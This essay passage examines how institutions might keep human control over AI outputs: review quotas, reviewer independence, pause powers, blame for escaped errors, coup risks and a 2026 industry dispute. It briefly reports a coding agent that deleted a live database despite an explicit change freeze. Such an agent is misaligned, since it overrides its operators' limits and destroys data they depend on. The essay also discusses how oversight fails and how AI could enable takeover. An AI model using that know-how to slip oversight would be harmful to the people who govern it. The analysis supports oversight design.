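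A performance standard would go further by capping the error rate after all checks and letting the firm decide how to meet the cap, with people, software or both. None of the rules in the table does this. Under such a standard, a lender with very accurate AI could stop reviewing most refusals before issuing them, while one with poor AI would have to do more than have someone sign off.

Errors in lending are hard to measure, though, because a lender learns whether the people it approves repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold. If it lent $1,000 each to 50 of them and 20% never repaid anything, it would lose $10,000, which is less than the lender in the example would spend on a week of prior review in Germany.

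An error rate also doesn't give a refused applicant an explanation or a chance to respond. A law could therefore let firms choose their checks before a decision, as long as they stay within a limit on errors, and keep everyone's right to a human hearing afterwards. Britain already gives people the right to a hearing but sets no limit on errors.

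## How should an institution be governed if people review most of its AI outputs?

Who controls the reviewers matters as much as how many outputs they review. If the people who run an AI system also appoint its reviewers, set their targets and choose what they see, they can make most of the reviews worthless while still meeting any rule on how many outputs must be reviewed.

### What should count as "most"?

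Suppose a benefits agency's AI produces 10,000 outputs a day, and 200 of them, such as decisions to stop someone's payments, account for 90% of the total stakes. If people review only those 200, they cover 2% of the outputs but 90% of the stakes.

If the agency must review a majority of outputs by number, it can comply with the least effort by having people approve easy ones. They could review 5,001 of the 9,800 minor outputs and cover only about 5% of the stakes. Managers could also raise the count by splitting each routine letter into several outputs that take seconds to approve.

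Weighting the majority by stakes directs review to serious decisions, but someone has to estimate the stakes, and managers who want less review can set the estimates low. The agency could also stop reviewing once it passed half of the total stakes. If the 200 serious outputs matter equally, reviewing 112 of them would be enough, and the people affected by the other 88 could lose their payments without anyone checking. It would be safer to have people review every output that could cause more than a set level of harm.

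Estimates of stakes also have to allow for repeated mistakes. Robodebt's unlawful debts averaged about A$4,000, so an agency that ranked debts one at a time might have put most of them below its threshold for review. But the error was in the income-averaging rule, which affected all of them. An agency should treat any rule that its AI applies to thousands of people as a single high-stakes output, and have people review it before the first decision goes out.

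### How many reviewers a majority takes

Suppose the agency grows to 50,000 outputs a day. Reviewing just over half of them at 4 minutes each takes about 1,667 hours. If each reviewer can spend 6 hours a day on reviews, the agency needs 278 reviewers at work every day, plus cover for holidays and sickness.

The number of reviewers needed doubles each time output doubles, so after three doublings the agency would need more than 2,200. If it kept the original 278, they would have 30 seconds per output and would be reviewing most outputs in name only. Requiring people to review most outputs therefore caps the agency's output at about twice its review capacity. Some people may want this limit because it slows automation, but it also delays decisions for the public and, in a business, loses work to faster rivals.

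Choosing which outputs to review by their stakes takes far fewer people. If 2% of the 50,000 outputs carry 90% of the stakes, 84 reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each of those 1,000 outputs. Each high-stakes output would get more than seven times as much review time, with less than a third of the staff.

### Who appoints the reviewers and sets their targets?

If the manager who runs the AI also sets the reviewers' targets, she can cut the time per output from 4 minutes to 2 and dismiss half of the 278 reviewers. The remaining reviewers would still check just over half of the outputs, so the change would show up only in a measure of what they catch.

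Ghanem discusses IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, which distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. In the benefits agency, technical independence would mean that reviewers reach their own view from the original documents, without relying on the AI's summary. Managerial independence would mean that they report to someone other than the head of AI operations, and financial independence would mean that she could not cut their budget. Companies often give their internal auditors similar protection by having them report to a committee of the board. Fixed terms would also help, because a reviewer whose contract comes up for renewal every three months has reason to please whoever renews it.

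Reviewers can have all this independence and still miss the AI's errors, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 10% of cases are hard. The AI gets 20% of these wrong, and reviewers miss 80% of its errors. In the other 90%, the AI gets 1% wrong and reviewers miss 20% of its errors. Overall, the AI is wrong in 2.9% of cases, and reviewers would miss 26% of errors planted evenly across all cases. Multiplying these two rates suggests about 0.75% of outputs go out wrong. The true figure is about 1.8%, because the AI makes most of its errors in the hard cases, where reviewers also miss the most.

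Ghanem therefore argues that institutions should measure independence instead of inferring it from an organisation chart. Two companies with separate owners, staff and budgets would meet the standard even if both used the same AI model and shared its blind spots. An outside firm that checks the agency's decisions with the agency's own model offers less protection than it appears to. A person can also lose independence by reading the AI's answer before forming a view.

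### Who decides what goes unreviewed?

Even when people review most of an institution's AI outputs, many go unreviewed. If the AI chooses which ones, that choice also needs review, because one mistake in it can hide thousands of others. People outside AI operations should approve the rule for deciding which outputs skip review, and regularly check a random sample of those outputs.

Kasneci and Kasneci propose three levels of control. An AI may take low-risk actions automatically, a person must confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones need verification through an independent channel. Some actions cannot wait for a person, such as disconnecting a computer that is sending stolen files to a hacker. For these, Ghanem suggests an "action envelope", in which an accountable person decides in advance what the AI may do without waiting for approval. Everything inside the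 envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The AI needs approval for any other action, and may not take it even if there is no time to wait for approval.

Ghanem also poses a serious challenge to majority review. He argues that good automated checks leave people with three jobs: deciding what the system should do, answering for it, and stopping it as a last resort. None of these requires anyone to approve individual outputs. If he is right, an institution could remain under human control while people reviewed very little. His argument is persuasive for work that software can check against a clear specification, such as testing whether a program leaks memory, but less so for deciding whether a parent's missed appointment justifies stopping her benefits, because that depends on circumstances nobody wrote into the specification.

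Reviewing most outputs does not guarantee control. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian governments could lose control of AI systems, describes officials who still sign decisions while machine infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. A minister who picks one of an AI's three options has reviewed its output, but she may never learn of a fourth that it left out. Her staff should sometimes draw up options before they see the AI's.

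### May reviewers stop the system?

A reviewer who can reject only one output at a time can do little about a fault that affects thousands, so she needs a way to pause every decision of the same kind. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what an AI agent has done or when to stop it. She therefore also needs to see totals, such as the number of payments the AI has stopped since Monday.

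Reviewers who can pause the system will sometimes do so by mistake. If each of the 278 reviewers does this once in 500 working days, the agency will have a false alarm about every two working days. To limit the disruption, the agency could let any reviewer stop one type of decision for an hour and require a second reviewer to extend the pause. Someone outside AI operations should decide when to restart, because the operators are under pressure to clear the backlog.

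The institution must also be able to stop the AI without relying on the AI. Ghanem notes that an attacker who has compromised a model may have compromised every check that runs on it. A simple automatic cut-off can act faster than a person, but someone still has to choose its threshold and answer for that choice.

Limiting what the AI can access is safer than relying on anyone to stop it in time. Ghanem describes a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes. The data survived because the platform had kept a copy. Afterwards, the vendor separated live data from test data, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

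### What if people and AI reviewers disagree?

When the AI and the human reviewer disagree, a third reviewer can settle the disagreement, preferably without knowing which view came from the AI. Human review has no effect if the AI's view always prevails, but always deferring to the person may let her overturn decisions that the AI got right.

Suppose an AI reviewer also checks the 25,000 outputs that people review each day, and the two disagree on 1,000 of them. If the person is right in 300 of these cases and the AI in the other 700, letting people decide leaves 700 errors and letting the AI decide leaves 300. Sending the disagreements to a third reviewer, a person who is right 80% of the time, leaves 200. At 15 minutes per case and $60 an hour, this third review costs $15,000 a day, or $150 for each of the 100 errors it prevents compared with following the AI. It is worth the money when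 an error would stop someone's benefits, but not when it would only misspell a street name.

Until a disagreement is resolved, the agency should normally choose the option it can undo more easily, which here means continuing to pay the claimant. It should also record who was right, by type of case. If people are right in 70% of disagreements about hardship but only 5% of those about arithmetic, the agency can let the AI settle the arithmetic and keep the third reviewer for hardship.

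### Who answers for an escaped error?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared people who take the blame for an automated system's failures to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". A newspaper column also titled *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car.

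A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The driver had reportedly been streaming a television show, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had chosen the software and given one person the job of watching a car that usually drove itself.

The benefits agency could easily put its reviewers in the same position. Suppose 2% of the 25,000 reviewed outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the 4 minutes allowed. About 200 errors a day would still get through, or three to four a week per reviewer. If the agency disciplined reviewers for every missed error, it would punish people for meeting the standard it had set. A reviewer should answer for skipping a check or hiding a doubt. Whoever set the 4-minute limit should answer for errors that a careful person would miss in that time. Whoever approved the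 sorting rule should answer for errors in the outputs that nobody reviewed.

Establishing who was at fault requires evidence, which the operators may prefer to withhold. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations guarantee an independent review, a clear procedure for reporting failures and access to incident records.

Reviewers also need auditors, and it matters who pays those auditors. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission website, compares the market for AI governance tools with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid for their own ratings. The post's warning about payment is sound, although it exaggerates in declaring human review finished because one leading law firm filed invented citations. A regulator could choose the benefits agency's auditors and pay them from a levy that the agency cannot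 withhold. The auditors would plant errors, recheck a sample of decisions and publish the share of errors that reviewers caught.

### Human review as a check on power

Some researchers value human involvement because it makes power harder to abuse. *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, notes that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and that these people can refuse.

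AI could remove the constraint of needing many people's cooperation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a few people with highly advanced AI could carry out a coup that would once have needed many conspirators. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly argues that a government could use AI to run surveillance without enlisting millions of citizens. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), governments have also had to avoid antagonising their police and soldiers, who could overthrow them or let others do so. Automating those forces would weaken this restraint.

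If an order takes effect only after many people have reviewed its parts, whoever gives the order again depends partly on their cooperation. Suppose each person asked to help with an abuse has an independent 10% chance of refusing and alerting others. The chance that at least one person does so is 27% with three engineers and nearly 100% with 278 reviewers.

The argument works only if reviewers recognise the abuse. A reviewer who sees one surveillance request may find nothing wrong with it, even if 10,000 such requests together target the opposition. Reviewers also need to be able to report what they find to a court, a legislature or the press without losing their jobs.

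A leader can also replace the reviewers with loyalists. If he replaces all 278 and each loyalist has only a 0.1% chance of refusing, the chance that anyone refuses falls to 24%. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* describes a cynical future in which leaders respond to the risk by installing their own allies to supervise AI labs. The commenter offers this for consideration without endorsing it, but it is a good reason not to let one person control appointments.

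*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* suggests that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. An institution can test for this by listing the ways to stop its AI or reverse its actions, such as a pause by reviewers, a court order, a cut in funding and a shutdown by the company that hosts it, and then looking for the smallest group that could block them all. If one official appoints the reviewers, controls the budget and holds the only administrator password, that official may be able to block every route alone, however many reviewers there are.

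Reviewers can also entrench themselves. They have an interest in keeping their jobs after the AI becomes better than they are, and they produce much of the evidence on whether they are still needed. They might hold up permits for projects they dislike, or threaten to stop work during a pay dispute. Having outsiders measure what share of errors reviewers catch, and assigning cases at random, would limit this power without making reviewers easy to dismiss.

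Another safeguard is to train the AI itself to refuse. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, instead of obeying only a chief executive or a president. Such systems could examine every output, which 278 people cannot. But somebody has to train them and verify their loyalties, and whoever controls the training could remove the safeguard from every copy at once. Human reviewers are harder to corrupt all at once, so using both methods is better than relying on either alone.

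### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should keep. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic believed humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue that once AI has been shown to prevent disasters better than people do, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical, and they cite self-driving cars as an example.

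Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a conference the same month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*, reports that Amodei too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing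 a cancer drug, and described his view on those as "mixed". He also said that people may need to limit how autonomously AI builds new AI.

Amodei's critics had some basis for their concern. In February, he had said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

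Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", writing that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed about the slogans. All these companies sell AI that does more and more work on its own, and each gains if the public trusts it more than its competitors.

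Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had started a related argument in a Harvard lecture in October. He criticised the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will inevitably take over from people in running companies and governments. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He argued that people who hold the consensus view had overestimated how quickly AI would displace workers. But he admitted he could be wrong. If autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, he said, society may have to give up many of liberalism's basic principles. Ball published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and said the views were his own.

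Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a large AI lab who expected AI to rule people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her. His remark supports Ball's claim that some people accept a handover because they think it is inevitable, not because they want it, though one anonymous remark does not show how common this view is.

Amodei and his rivals agree more than their words suggest, since both sides reject government by AI and sell AI that automates tasks. But they do not say when automating a task becomes governing. The benefits agency's AI is doing a task when it calculates a payment under rules that people wrote, but it is making policy if it also decides, claim by claim, what counts as hardship. In the quoted remarks, none of the leaders gives a rule for how much of this work people should review.

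### Comparing four designs

The table applies four designs to the agency with 50,000 outputs a day.

| Design | What people review | Reviewers needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human majority | Just over 25,000 outputs a day, at 4 minutes each | 278 | Managers can meet the quota with easy cases or rushed reviews |
| Human review by stake | The 1,000 most serious outputs a day, at 30 minutes each | 84 | Whoever rates the stakes controls what people see |
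| Citizen or outside panel | 300 randomly chosen outputs a month | 24 part-time members | Most errors have already taken effect |
| Exemptions that expire | Every type of output without a current exemption | Varies, plus a reserve | Renewal can become a formality |

A rule that people review a fixed majority of outputs is easy for outsiders to understand, and it keeps the institution dependent on many people's cooperation. It suits an institution that makes a few serious decisions, such as a parole board. In a high-volume agency, reviewers would spend most of their time on outputs that hardly matter.

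Reviewing outputs according to their stakes is a better use of staff, but someone independent has to control how the stakes are rated. A citizens' panel could do this. The Fulcrum's *Beyond the ballot* (2026) proposes restoring faith in democratic government with a permanent chamber of citizens chosen by lot. Choosing the panel the same way would make it hard for the head of an agency to pack it with allies, though the proposal itself is not about AI.

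A panel could review only a sample of the agency's 25,000 daily outputs. If 24 members each read 50 cases a month at 10 minutes per case, each would spend about eight hours a month, and the panel would cover 300 cases with four readers per case. If members could reliably recognise errors and found none, the agency could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its outputs were wrong. Members would need expert help with technical cases. The agency's managers should not choose the experts, because whoever briefed the members could steer them.

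Permission to skip review should expire, as Utah's exemptions for AI prescribing do, unless an independent body renews it. If the duty to review expired instead, people who want less review would only have to wait. The agency should stagger the expiry dates, or it could suddenly need hundreds of reviewers when every exemption lapses on the same day. To prevent reviewers from entrenching themselves, the independent body should also examine whether each remaining review still catches enough errors, or adds enough legitimacy, to justify its cost.

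The agency can combine these designs. It could have people review the 1,000 most serious outputs for 30 minutes each and a random 1% of the rest for 10 minutes each, which would take about 97 reviewers. A citizens' panel could approve the stake ratings, and every exemption from review could expire after a year. People would then review about 3% of the outputs, which would account for about 90% of the stakes. The agency should publish both figures, because "most" could refer to the number of outputs or to their stakes.
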